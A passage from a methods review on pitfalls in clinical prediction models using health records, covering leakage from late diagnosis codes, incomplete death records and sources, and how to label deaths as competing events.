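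Tests on published models show how much such traces can contribute. *OncoTraj* (2026) provides a benchmark for predicting when lung cancers stop responding to the drug osimertinib. In an early version, two inputs included tumour DNA results from after the prediction date, some from close to the time the cancer progressed. This leak produced an AUROC of 0.92, which fell to chance when the researchers removed the later results. Almost every patient in the cohort eventually progressed, so the yes-or-no label in that version left hardly anything to predict.

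The effect can also be modest. *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* removed the codes for lymph node metastasis (C77), a lump or swelling, difficulty swallowing and severe weight loss from its models' inputs. The best model's C-index, which extends the AUROC to time-to-event data, fell from 0.916 to 0.882. Difficulty swallowing is an early symptom as well as a reason for a cancer work-up, so leakage does not explain all of the drop.

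A fixed prediction date works for patient B but not for every patient. A fifth patient, E, has a scan that shows liver metastases in month 5, but the first code comes in month 8. The researchers assume that E has no metastasis at month 6 and count the code in month 8 as a new event, even though the scan report is in the observation window. Late codes also cause errors at the end of the period. If a scan shows metastasis in month 17 and the code follows in month 20, the patient gets a negative label, because the researchers count only codes from months 7 to 18.

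### What late codes do to the AUROC

Suppose a study uses a 30-day gap and half of its positive patients got their code more than 30 days late. The model has an AUROC of 0.95 for these patients, because their records already mention the metastasis, and 0.70 for the other half. The study will report

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825.

A simple average is correct because the two groups of positive patients form the same number of pairs. With 100 positive and 1,000 negative patients, there are 100,000 pairs. The 50 positive patients with late codes form 50,000 of them, and the model ranks 95% of those (47,500) correctly. The other 50 positive patients form the remaining 50,000, and the model ranks 70% of those (35,000) correctly. The model therefore ranks 82,500 of the 100,000 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.825.

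In general, if a share *p* of the positives have late codes,

AUROC = *p* × AUROC(late) + (1 − *p*) × AUROC(rest).

The identity holds because every pair contains exactly one positive patient, so each pair belongs to one of the two groups. The number of negatives cancels out. Both groups must be compared with the same negatives and scored by the same model. The formula no longer applies if researchers match each positive patient to particular controls and compare only within the matched sets.

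The study reports only the AUROC of 0.825, but readers would like to know the 0.70. The formula gives that value for any assumed share of late codes, and the table lists the results for a reported 0.825.

| Positives with a code later than the gap | AUROC for the rest, if 0.95 for late codes | AUROC for the rest, if 1.00 for late codes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
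| 65% | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The last column is a lower limit because no model can score above 1.00 on the patients with late codes. If 65% of the codes are late, a model with a respectable overall score of 0.825 may do no better than chance on the patients whose metastasis was still unknown.

Removing patients with late codes from the test set gives a fair estimate of that model's performance, but the model was still trained on such patients. It may have learned mainly to recognise scan reports rather than weaker signs that come earlier.

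### Events coded after the data end

Researchers miss any code that enters the record after they extract their data. If the data end in December and a metastasis found in November gets its code in February, the patient looks like a negative. Deaths can also reach the data late. These errors mostly affect patients with the latest prediction dates, many of whom also lack the full follow-up period.

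*Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can raise its AUROC by giving high scores to recent records. Scanners, laboratory methods and documentation habits change over the years, so the inputs often indicate roughly when they were recorded. If the data end two years after a patient's record, that patient cannot count as event-free for five years, and a standard evaluation includes the patient only if the event has already happened. All the recent patients in the evaluation are therefore positives. Xu and colleagues found this effect in simulations and in a real set of mammograms.

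Studies that label everyone without a code as negative have the opposite bias. Recent patients have had less time to get a code, so a model can learn to associate recent records with low risk.

Xu and colleagues recommend that a study predicting events over *n* years have at least *n* years of possible follow-up after its latest prediction date. If it doesn't, researchers can drop the most recent patients or predict over a shorter period. Labels based on codes need even longer follow-up, to leave time for the coding. A 12-month prediction with coding delays of up to 4 months needs 16 months of data after the last prediction date. Requiring longer follow-up excludes the newest patients, who are the most similar to those the model would be used for.

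A simple check is to use the prediction date itself as the risk score and calculate its AUROC. The date contains no information about the individual patient, so an AUROC well away from 0.5 suggests an error. It could also reflect a real change in the event rate over the years.

Unequal follow-up can have a large effect on a model's AUROC. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) describes a model that predicts which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease. The original analysis had an AUROC of 0.934, but patients who developed the disease had been observed for a different length of time than those who did not. Limiting follow-up to four years for everyone reduced the AUROC to 0.833, and further corrections raised it to 0.859.

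### Discharge codes as inputs

The same late codes also cause trouble when researchers use them as inputs. A model that predicts death during a hospital stay should not use the final codes of that stay. To test the effect of including them, Ramadan and colleagues used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a hospital in Boston. Their three models used only the stay's diagnosis codes as inputs, with no vital signs, blood tests or drugs, yet predicted death in hospital with AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976. This was better than published models that used the same hospital's data with many more kinds of input.

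The most informative codes explain the result, because they included brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care, which describe a patient who is dying or has died. Other codes helped for less obvious reasons. For example, the code for a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important input in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code is a sign that the patient will probably survive. A researcher who removed only the codes with an obvious link to death would miss this one.

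Prediction models for events during a hospital stay commonly use codes from that same stay as inputs. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, starting with those that had the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted something that happens during the stay, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used codes from that stay as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this. The review does not show how common the error is in private hospital data.

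American hospitals also record whether each condition was present on admission. This flag does not solve the problem, because coders add it retrospectively, after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using only data that the system had stored by the prediction date. For diagnoses, that may mean codes from earlier admissions or a dated problem list that doctors keep during the stay.

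Leaving out diagnosis codes does not always keep later information out of a model. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) excluded the MIMIC-IV codes from a model that predicts death after 48 hours of intensive care. The researchers then found that an earlier version had also used the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. They removed it and replaced all their earlier results.

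### The prediction date for patients without the event

Researchers who count back from the event need another rule for patients who never had it, and many use the last recorded contact. For *PANCDetect*, a model for pancreatic cancer, researchers used the end of each control patient's observation period, then cut back the records of both groups by the same number of months. In *An Order-Sensitive Hierarchical Neural Model for Early Lung Cancer Detection*, data for patients with lung cancer stop five months before diagnosis, and data for other patients stop one month before their last visit to the general practitioner. *Effective Representations of Clinical Notes* (2017) placed every prediction six months before the end of the patient's record, whether the record ended with a visit or a death, and acknowledged that this probably biased the results.

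A patient's last contact can also be identified only in hindsight. Controls who remain in care have their last contact shortly before the data end, while the cancer patients' diagnoses are spread over all the years. The model may then separate 2015 cancer patients from 2024 controls by a drug that was not yet on the market in 2015. For some controls, the last contact is the last because they died, and patients receive a lot of medical care in the months before death.

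Controls may also have longer records. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) warns that a model can learn to predict lower risk for patients with longer histories. Its remedy is to choose prediction times so that patients with and without the event have been in hospital for similar lengths of time.

Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, measured how much easier it is to predict death in hospital when the prediction is timed backward from the end of the stay. Across 49,909 admissions, a model that made its prediction 24 hours before the patient died or went home had an AUROC of 0.963. Patients who will go home tomorrow usually look well, and those who will die tomorrow usually look very ill. A doctor on the ward also has to judge the patients in between, without knowing whose stay will end in 24 hours.

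The model did much worse when tested on predictions made at a set time after admission. The choice of dates also mattered in training. On realistic test data, models trained on dates counted from admission reached 0.882, while those trained on dates counted back from the end reached 0.831. For predicting low blood potassium, the figures were 0.829 and 0.740. A more recent intensive-care study, *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, used the last 48 hours before death or discharge and likewise reports substantially lower accuracy over the whole stay.

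Better dates for the controls solve only part of the problem. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues showed this in *Temporal bias in case-control design* (2021) by using American insurance claims to predict childbirth, where the true course of events is well known. They studied 30,000 women who gave birth in 2015 and 30,000 matched women who did not. They trained some models on one month of claims from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the controls. The women who gave birth were all pregnant by then, so their claims were full of prenatal care, and the models did very well on test data of the same kind.

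The researchers then used the same models to predict from January claims who would give birth that year, and the models performed much worse. Women who gave birth in October or later were often not yet pregnant in January, or had only just become pregnant, and the models confidently predicted that they would not give birth. Models trained on January claims from the start did better, and their scores reflected the uncertainty of predicting so early. The more complex type of model did better than the simpler one on the artificial task but worse on the realistic one, so a better algorithm does not fix the problem with this design.

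The safest remedy is to use the same milestone for all patients, such as six months after the cancer diagnosis. Researchers can also make predictions at regular intervals for everyone, as a hospital system might, but patients with long stays then appear many times in the training data. When Sherman and colleagues sampled six predictions per admission to prevent this, the AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.900.

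If a study must count back from the event, Yuan and colleagues recommend using a random interval for each patient. The intervals have to be long enough to cover the whole change from healthy to ill, which is hard to ensure for a cancer that may grow for years before anyone finds it.

### Remedies for late codes and their limits

The most direct remedy is to date the event from the scan, the biopsy or the first note that mentions the metastasis, and to use codes only to find patients worth checking. This takes staff time or an accurate text-processing program, and it does not help with patients whose scans are at another hospital.

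When chart review is possible for only some patients, statistical methods can combine its results with diagnosis codes. Treating approximate event dates as true can substantially bias a risk model, according to *Risk Prediction with Imperfect Survival Outcome Information from Electronic Health Records* (2021). The paper develops a method that combines data from a small group of patients with reliable event status and a large group with only approximate event dates, and applies it to obesity.

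Even an exact diagnosis date falls after the first suspicion of disease. The Dutch study of general practitioners' notes cites a median of 49 days from the first visit with a symptom of lung cancer to the confirmed diagnosis, including 21 days after the referral. A study with exact dates therefore still needs a gap between the data used for prediction and the diagnosis date.

The easiest change is to lengthen the gap. The Dutch team compared gaps of two to six months and chose five months, which had the highest AUROC, although the differences were not statistically significant. That gap placed the prediction about four months before a typical referral. Choosing the gap by AUROC is risky because leakage also raises the AUROC.

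Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, removed the last three months before diagnosis from the records of American veterans. As they had expected, this lowered the scores. With the exclusion, the AUROC for cancer within three years was 0.822. Among the high-risk patients who developed cancer, only 37% were diagnosed more than 100 days after the prediction.

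A longer gap helps only if it exceeds the delay. For the prostate patients of Phuong and colleagues, even a 15-month gap would leave about a quarter with a diagnosis before the prediction date, and few clinicians would want to ignore more than a year of recent data. A longer gap also makes prediction itself harder. *TrajOnco* (2026) predicted several cancers with gaps from six months to five years, and accuracy generally fell as the gap grew. Accuracy changed little for liver cancer, but for colorectal cancer it was clearly higher at six months than at one year. This drop may mean that the shorter gap included data from the diagnostic work-up, or that early colorectal cancer leaves few signs in the record until the last year before diagnosis, and the AUROC alone cannot distinguish between the two.

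Researchers can also remove data that reveal the diagnosis, such as metastasis codes in the inputs or sentences that mention metastasis in the notes, as Rugolon and colleagues did in one test on the Karolinska data. If accuracy falls sharply, the model was relying on those data. If accuracy stays the same, the model may be using other traces of the diagnosis that no list of words or codes fully covers, such as a new drug, a referral or more frequent blood tests.

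Researchers can repeat the whole analysis under several assumed delays. For example, they might move every positive patient's event date one, four and then fifteen months earlier, and each time reset the prediction dates, rebuild the inputs, and train and test a new model. If the results hardly change, late codes are unlikely to explain them. Moving every date by the same amount is crude, because many codes arrive without delay and some arrive more than a year late. Drawing a separate delay for each patient from those measured at the same hospital is more realistic.

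Such a measurement can be small. Phuong and colleagues needed only 100 charts. If the reviewed patients are a random sample of the positives in the test set, the charts also show which patients had a code later than the gap. Researchers can then calculate the AUROC separately for these patients and for the rest, against the same negatives. In the example with an AUROC of 0.825, this would show the AUROC of 0.70.

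## Finding out which patients have died

Doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient is dead, and American authorities register nearly every death. By 10 May 2026 the national statistics agency had processed 99.9% of the death records for 2025, according to HealthDay's *CDC overall US death rate reduced from 2024 to 2025* (2026). But the hospitals that treated the patients have no systematic way to get this information, so their data can list someone who died at home as alive for years after the death.

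Researchers have to look for deaths in several places. They need the dates of death even when they are predicting another outcome, such as metastasis, because a patient who has died can no longer develop it.

### The hospital's own record

The easiest source is the date-of-death field in the hospital's record. It is reliable for deaths in the hospital but captures only some of the deaths elsewhere, as *Recombinant shingles vaccination and the risk of cardiovascular events* notes about TriNetX, a network that pools hospital records. The field is usually good enough for a model that predicts death during a hospital stay, but usually not for one that predicts death within a year.

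Sanz Vidorreta, Dudley and colleagues (2024), in *Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased*, counted the deaths missing from patient records at UCLA's health system in Los Angeles. They followed 11,698 adults who had serious illnesses such as cancer or heart failure and had visited a primary care clinic at least twice in a year. By December 2022 the health system had marked 2,920 of them as dead. The team compared the rest with California's public death file and found 676 more deaths. Its records therefore listed 19% of the 3,596 dead patients as alive, on average 19.8 months after they died.

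The true share is probably higher. The team accepted a match only if the names, sex and birth date were identical, so a misspelled name could cause them to miss a death. The patients were also in a trial of advance care planning, and staff marked a patient as dead when letters or surveys sent for the trial came back with news of the death. A hospital without such a trial would have missed some of these deaths.

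The patients wrongly listed as alive were slightly older than those marked as dead (79.9 against 78.1 years). After adjustment for other characteristics, they were more likely to be women, to have Medicare and to live in a socially vulnerable area, and less likely to speak Spanish. Race and ethnicity made no clear difference. The team could not say why these groups differed. Some deaths were missing because nobody had filled in the field. In 23 of the 71 charts the team reviewed, the record already contained a note, discharge summary or death certificate that reported the death.

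Hospital records can also miss more deaths among patients with weaker ties to the hospital. Sunog, Magdamo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Primary Care Indications to Improve the Quality of Electronic Health Record*, studied people with type 2 diabetes in a Massachusetts hospital network. They used name, sex, birth date and postcode to find 3,638 of these patients among the state's registered deaths for 2014 to 2021. The hospital record was missing the deaths of 42.9% of those without a primary care doctor in the network and 25.6% of those with one. It missed a similar share, 25.4%, among the tenth of patients with the most visits.

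### The Social Security Death Master File

American researchers often turn next to the Death Master File, a list of deaths that the Social Security Administration compiles while running its benefit programmes. The agency receives death reports from families, funeral homes, banks, states and others, but its *Requesting SSA’s Death Information* warns that its records do not cover every death in the country. Only certain federal and state agencies can get the full file, and the version sold to everyone else leaves out the deaths that states reported.

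That exclusion began in November 2011 and removed about 4.2 million existing records. Older studies estimated the file's sensitivity at 71% to 83%, but it can now be much lower. In a large group of Americans diagnosed with advanced lung cancer between 2011 and 2015, the file contained only 35% of the deaths.

The main advantage of the Limited Access Death Master File is speed, because buyers can get weekly updates. By law, anyone without certification must wait three calendar years to see each death. Certification costs $2,930 a year, according to *Limited Access Death Master File (LADMF)* from NTIS, the federal office that sells the file. A subscription costs about another $7,000 a year.

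Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region*, compared the Death Master File with the records of two health systems in Texas. The two systems shared 904,581 patients between 2007 and 2020. Of these, 19,691 were listed as dead in at least one of the three sources, but only 209 in all three. System A listed 74% of these deaths, the Death Master File 27% and system B 20%.

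Part of the difference between the hospitals arose because some patients stopped going to one of them. System A recorded 11,768 deaths that system B did not, and 41% of those patients had stopped going to B but still visited A. A hospital is more likely to hear about a death if it was the last to treat the patient.

Some of the 19,691 people were probably alive. Of the patients whom the Death Master File listed as dead, 8.5% had a hospital visit more than a year after their supposed death. Wang and colleagues had linked the file partly by names that sound alike, which can attach a stranger's death to a patient. They had no reference standard, so they could not calculate how many deaths each source missed. They report a kappa of −0.31, which would mean less agreement than chance, but that figure compares agreement among all three sources with the agreement expected by chance between two. Measuring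 agreement pair by pair, as this form of kappa requires, gives about 0.18 from their counts, which is still poor.

False deaths in the file itself are normally rare. American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks* reports the Social Security Administration's estimate that they make up less than a third of 1% of the roughly 3 million death reports it receives each year. In April 2025, however, the agency deliberately recorded about 6,300 living immigrants as dead. It corrected their records in early June, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* (2025). Researchers with a copy of the file from those weeks should replace it.

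### State files and the National Death Index

State death files are based on death certificates, so they are nearly complete for deaths within the state, but they miss patients who die elsewhere. The public version of California's file has no Social Security numbers, so the UCLA team had to match on names and birth dates. Many states give banks a fuller version of their files to help prevent fraud but don't give it to hospitals.

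The National Death Index combines the states' records and is the most complete source in the country. CDC's *National Death Index* describes more than 115 million records going back to 1979. Earlier studies found that the index contained 87% to 97% of deaths. Researchers send in a list of patients and receive possible matches, with the date and state of death. For a higher fee, they also receive the causes of death.

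The prices are modest. CDC charges $350 per application plus 15 cents per patient for each year searched, so a ten-year search for 4,000 patients costs $350 + 4,000 × 10 × $0.15 = $6,350. The delay and the conditions of use are bigger drawbacks. The final file for a calendar year appears at least 12 months after the year ends, although researchers can get preliminary records much sooner. The index is open only to medical and public health research, so a hospital cannot use it to keep its own records up to date.

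### Cancer registries and national registers

For cancer patients, a registry may already have linked their records to death records. Gensheimer, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of Electronic Medical Record Follow-Up Data for Estimating the Survival Time*, studied 4,077 patients at Stanford who were diagnosed with metastatic cancer between 2008 and 2014. The cancer registry contained 3,140 deaths, compared with 1,301 in the hospital record.

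Median survival, the time by which half of the patients have died, was 58.7 months when estimated from the hospital record alone and 20.8 months when the registry's data were added. The usual method of estimating survival assumes that patients who drop out of the data are as likely to survive as those who remain, but at Stanford many had dropped out because they were dying or already dead.

The Stanford registry includes only patients who were diagnosed or first treated there, so it can't provide death records for those who arrived later in their care. Registries also take time to gather data. In Britain, their data on a new cancer are usually complete within two years of diagnosis, according to *UK Biobank*, an account of a large British cohort study.

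A registry itself needs a good source of information on deaths. German registries check with the authorities whether their patients are alive, as *Research with cancer registry data in radiation oncology* explains. When researchers linked a registry in Brazil to the state's death file, they found 813 additional deaths, and estimated survival fell for every type of tumour (*Deterministic linkage for improving follow-up time in a Brazilian population-based cancer registry*).

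National death registers make it much easier to find out which patients have died. A register of children and young people with cancer in Yorkshire receives English death registrations and checks them against other national health data. It has lost track of fewer than 0.1% of its patients, according to *Data Resource Profile*. The linked data also show who has left the country, which matters because an emigrant's death abroad may never reach the register. But hospitals have to link their own records to the death data. *Optimizing the Retrieval of the Vital Status of Cancer Patients* reports that French hospitals, too, often fail to record deaths that happen outside the hospital, and it uses the government's open death data to find them.

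### Combining incomplete sources

Several American companies sell patient data that combines hospital records with death information from other sources. Curtis, Griffith and colleagues (2018), in *Development and Validation of a High‐Quality Composite Real‐World Mortality Endpoint*, tested the data of one of these companies, Flatiron Health, against the National Death Index. The table shows the results for 10,195 patients with advanced lung cancer, where a positive label means a recorded death.

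| Source of deaths | Label sensitivity | Label specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security file alone | 35% | 99% |
| Death field in the clinics' records | 66% | 97% |
| Death field and commercial death data | 84% | 96% |
| The same, plus the Social Security file | 89% | 96% |
| The same, plus deaths found by reading notes and letters | 91% | 96% |

The Social Security file was still worth adding because it contained deaths that the other sources lacked. Reading the notes took the most work and added only two percentage points to the share of deaths found. The dates of death were accurate, with 97% falling within 15 days of the date in the index. Combining sources also reduced the differences between practices in the share of deaths found. Among the larger practices, the lower quartile rose from 57% with the death field alone to 85% with the combined data.

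Carrigan, Whipple and colleagues (2019), in *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses*, examined how much the remaining 9% affected survival estimates. Estimated median survival was 2.5% to 8.1% too long, depending on the group of patients. For those treated with platinum drugs, it was 9.5 months instead of 9.0. When the team deleted deaths at random until the sensitivity was 63%, close to that of the death field alone, that estimate rose to 12.3 months, and the error in another group reached 53%.

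Comparisons between groups were less affected by missing deaths, provided that the data missed them equally often in both groups. When the researchers used the index for both groups, patients with a mutation in the EGFR gene had a death rate 10% lower than patients without it. When they kept the index for patients with the mutation but used data with 63% sensitivity for those without it, the death rate in the mutation group appeared 26% higher. A similar problem arises when a model is trained on data from several hospitals and some record deaths more completely than others.

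The combined data captured 91% of deaths overall, but the share they missed varied by race and region. The published counts show that they missed about 15% of deaths among Black patients and 8% among white patients. They missed 18% in the western United States and 5% in the Midwest.

Newer validations have had mixed results. Kapilivsky, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Composite Mortality End Point*, tested data from the company Tempus on 17,597 patients with advanced cancer. Adding outside sources raised the sensitivity from 17% to 82%. When calculated for deaths by a fixed time, sensitivity was 96% at 6 months and 98% at 24 months. According to the abstract, these higher figures are due to appropriate handling of patients lost to follow-up, so they probably do not apply to a study that counts every patient without a recorded death as a survivor.

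The company ConcertAI achieved a higher sensitivity in *Validation of an all-source composite mortality endpoint in the US population*, at 95.0% among 32,358 cancer patients. Insurance claims, which record deaths in hospital, contributed 5.2 percentage points of this. Median survival differed from that calculated with the index by 4.5 days in metastatic cancer and 12.2 days in earlier stages. Sensitivity was again lowest in the West, at 90.1%.

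Specificity in this study was 98% for early breast cancer but only 60% for metastatic pancreatic cancer. Of roughly 104 patients with metastatic pancreatic cancer who had no death recorded in the index, ConcertAI listed about 42 as dead. This cancer kills quickly, so the index had probably missed many of these deaths. Another comparison, described in AJMC's *Can RWD sources estimate OS in oncology research*, also found deaths in other sources that were missing from the index. Tests against the index may therefore overstate how many patients are wrongly listed as dead. The companies were also testing their own products. A hospital that buys the data can't assume it will be as complete for patients without cancer.

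### False survivors in a model that predicts death

If researchers treat everyone without a recorded death as alive, they mislabel the patients whose deaths were missed. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients die within a year and the record contains 66% of those deaths. The apparent risk is then 19.8% (198 deaths) instead of 30%, and a model trained on these labels will predict risks that are about a third too low. Testing the model on patients from the same hospital will not reveal the error, because their labels have the same problem. In that test, a model that predicts the true risks will appear to overestimate them.

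The error is worse when the record misses more deaths in one group than in another. In the Massachusetts study, patients without a primary care doctor in the network died at about twice the rate of patients of the same age and sex who had one. Suppose the true risks are 20% for patients without such a doctor and 10% for patients with one, and the record misses 42.9% of deaths in the first group and 25.6% in the second. The apparent risks are then 11.4% and 7.4%. A model that can tell the groups apart would estimate the first group's risk at 1.5 times the second's, when it is really twice as high. If the two groups had the same true risk, the model would give the lower score to patients without a primary care doctor in the network.

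A model can also learn patterns in where people die. Patients who enter hospice care at home are close to death, but the hospital may never record their deaths. If enough of them count as survivors, the model could treat a hospice referral as a sign of lower risk.

Leaving out patients who disappear from the record causes a different error. In *Use of EMR data to validate performance of machine learning prognostic models*, Raclin, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a model on Stanford's registry data to predict which patients with metastatic cancer would survive for more than a year. When they tested it on 1,184 patients whose survival they knew from the registry, the AUROC was 0.760 and the calibration was good. In the hospital's data, 335 of these patients were lost to follow-up within the year. When the team used that data and tested the model only on the other 849, the AUROC was almost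 the same, at 0.771, but the model seemed to underestimate survival, presumably because many of the 335 had died and the remaining patients had an unusually high survival rate.

This is encouraging for hospitals that have only their own data and want to check whether a model still ranks patients well. However, the model was trained on the registry's nearly complete death records, so the test does not show how well a model trained on the hospital's death field would rank patients.

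### Choosing sources and a cut-off date

For a retrospective American study of death after discharge, the National Death Index is usually worth its price. Adding the hospital's own records of deaths helps because the index misses some. A hospital monitoring a model in use can't wait for the index or use it for routine purposes, so it needs a state death file or a commercial file that combines several sources. Where a national death register exists, researchers should link to it from the start.

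Combining sources requires a rule for conflicting dates. Curtis and colleagues took any date on which two sources agreed and otherwise preferred the Social Security file, then the commercial data, then the clinic's record. The dates were identical for more than 92% of patients whose deaths appeared in at least two sources. They also deleted impossible dates, such as a death date before the diagnosis.

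Visits recorded after a supposed death are another sign that the patient may be alive. One UCLA patient matched California's death file on name, sex and birth date but had 317 entries in the hospital record after the listed date of death, and chart review confirmed that the patient was alive.

A few later entries in a patient's record are weak evidence that the patient is still alive. The 71 dead patients in UCLA's chart review had 274 entries after their deaths, including 85 letters about flu shots, 72 appointments and 8 requests for repeat prescriptions. A rule that counts any entry as a sign of life would have labeled some of these patients as alive. Researchers should count only events that require the patient to be present, such as a blood test or an infusion.

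A long gap in a patient's record can also suggest that the patient has died. Among lung cancer patients whose deaths the combined data had missed, Carrigan and colleagues found that the last recorded visit or treatment was within a month of death for 39% and within four months for 74%. If a patient with advanced cancer suddenly stops coming and no complete death source is available, researchers should label the outcome unknown and report the number of such patients. They can then repeat the analysis with these patients counted as dead.

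The cut-off date should be the last day for which all the necessary sources are complete. Records of hospital deaths reach researchers within days, while records of deaths at home may take a year or more. A later cut-off makes recent patients seem to live longer, much as late diagnosis codes make them seem free of metastasis. *Association of emotional support with quality of life, mental health, and survival*, a study of older adults with cancer, avoided this by ending everyone's follow-up on 15 May 2022, the last day covered by its linked death data.

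For a study that starts in December 2026, the newest final National Death Index file can cover deaths up to the end of 2024. If the model predicts death within 12 months, the last usable prediction date is 31 December 2023. The preliminary records for 2025, which should be nearly complete by then, would move that date a year later, but the researchers would have to repeat the search once the final file appears.

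## Labelling patients who die before the outcome is recorded

Even with complete death records, researchers have to decide how to label a patient who died without a code for the outcome. Patients C and D both died in month 14 without a metastasis code, but only C had metastasis. The same problem arises with relapse, dementia or any other illness that can be uncoded when a patient dies.

When a patient dies before the outcome is recorded, researchers can count the death as a negative, count it as a positive, exclude the patient, or treat death as a competing event, meaning a separate outcome after which the predicted one can no longer occur. Suppose the predicted outcome is metastasis, and researchers follow 1,000 cancer patients for a year after the prediction date. Of these patients, 300 get a metastasis code, 200 die without one, and 500 survive without one. Of the 200 who died, 90 had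 metastasis. For simplicity, assume that all 300 codes are correct and that none of the 500 survivors without a code has metastasis. The true number of cases is then 390, a risk of 39%.

| Rule for the 200 uncoded deaths | Positive | Negative | Errors | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as negative | 300 | 700 | 90 cases missed | 30% |
| Count as positive | 500 | 500 | 110 false cases | 50% |
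| Exclude | 300 | 500 | None among the 800 who remain | 37.5% |
| Competing event | 300 | 500, with 200 deaths kept separate | 90 cases hidden among the deaths | 30% |

### Counting the death as a negative

A patient who dies without metastasis will never develop it, so a negative label is correct for 110 of the 200. It is wrong for the other 90, which gives a label sensitivity of 300/390, or 77%. The rule is popular because it takes no extra work, and Rugolon and colleagues used it for the Karolinska data. It also helps where death records are incomplete, because a patient without a code gets the same label whether or not the hospital recorded the death.

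A missing diagnosis code is weaker evidence that a patient did not have the condition if the patient has died. In the English colorectal cancer data of Almilaji and colleagues, 43.5% of patients whose metastasis was recorded in the registry but not in the diagnosis codes died of cancer within a year, as did 7.4% of patients with metastasis recorded in neither source. These figures imply that about 31% of the uncoded patients who died of cancer within a year had metastasis at diagnosis, compared with about 4% of the other uncoded patients. The calculation excludes patients whose metastasis status was missing from the registry.

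### Counting the death as a positive

Some researchers assume that a cancer patient who dies without a recorded progression probably had one. *Final report on North Central Cancer Treatment Group N0877 (alliance)* (2025) describes a trial that applied this assumption to patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Patients who died without documented progression counted as having progressed at the time of death, unless there was evidence that they had not.

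In the 1,000-patient example, this rule labels all 390 true cases as positive but adds 110 false positives, so the label PPV is 390/500, or 78%. It produces slightly more wrong labels than counting the deaths as negative (110 against 90), but would produce fewer if more than half of the uncoded deaths had followed a metastasis.

The share of deaths unrelated to the cancer depends on patients' age and type of cancer. *Age-dependent differences in survival of patients with early breast cancer* (2026) reports that 17.3% of 510 deaths in three trials were unrelated to breast cancer. The figure was 7.0% for patients aged 50 or younger and 33.3% for those over 65.

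Even a death from cancer does not prove metastasis. In *Cancer mortality and competing causes of death in older adults with cancer* (2023), cancer caused 90% of deaths among patients with metastasis and 72% among patients without it. Some patients in the second group may have developed metastasis before they died. Glioblastoma rarely spreads to other organs, so a death from it is good evidence of progression but poor evidence of metastasis.

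Counting deaths as positives also makes the metastasis hard to date, because the date of death is only the latest date it could have occurred. If the researchers set the prediction date one month before the event, the observation window for these 200 patients ends just a month before death, and the model can score well by identifying people who are dying.

### Excluding the patient

Excluding the 200 dead patients leaves 800 patients, all correctly labelled, but it also removes 90 of the 390 patients with metastasis, including many of the sickest. The apparent risk of 37.5% is close to the true 39% only by chance. If 20 of the dead patients had metastasis instead of 90, the true risk would be 32%, but exclusion would still give 37.5%.

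The more serious problem is that the rule depends on what happens after the prediction date. On that date, a clinician cannot know which patients will die without a code for the outcome, so nobody can apply the model only to the kind of patients it was built for. Excluding people who died before the prediction date does not cause this problem, because no one would need a prediction for them.

### Treating death as a competing event

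The fourth rule separates three outcomes: 30% of the patients get a metastasis code, 20% die without one and 50% survive without one. The 30% is the cumulative incidence of coded metastasis, which is the share of all patients, including those who die first, who have had the event by a given time. The other 70% includes the patients who died without a code. As *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (2004) points out, one minus the cumulative incidence also includes patients who had the competing event first.

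Many studies instead censor patients who die. Censoring ends a patient's follow-up on a certain day and treats what would have happened later as unknown. This is reasonable for someone who moves abroad and may still develop metastasis there. The usual calculation, the Kaplan-Meier method, assumes that censored patients have the same later risk as those still under observation. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* (2011) explains that a patient who dies after a joint replacement cannot have a second operation, so censoring deaths makes the risk of a second operation look too high.

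The size of the error depends on when the deaths occur. Suppose that 150 of the 300 metastasis codes arrive in the first six months, all 200 deaths happen at month 6, and the other 150 codes arrive afterwards. In the first half of the year, 15% of the 1,000 patients get a code. In the second half, 150 of the remaining 650 do, or 23.1%. To find the cumulative incidence, researchers multiply the risk in each half by the share of patients who are alive and free of metastasis when it begins:

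1.00 × 0.15 + 0.65 × 0.231 = 0.30.

If they censor the deaths, the calculation becomes

1.00 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.231 = 0.346.

The 0.85 is the share of patients who would have entered the second half if nobody had died. The method in effect adds 46 metastases among the 200 patients who died, as if they had lived on with the survivors' risk.

Real errors can be larger. In *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021) tested a widely recommended equation for predicting kidney failure on 13,489 Swedish patients with advanced kidney disease. The equation predicted an average five-year risk of 41%. When the team censored deaths, the observed risk was also 41%, so the calibration looked perfect, but the cumulative incidence was only 31%. With censoring, the estimated shares of patients who would develop kidney failure, die without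 it or remain free of both added up to 120% at five years.

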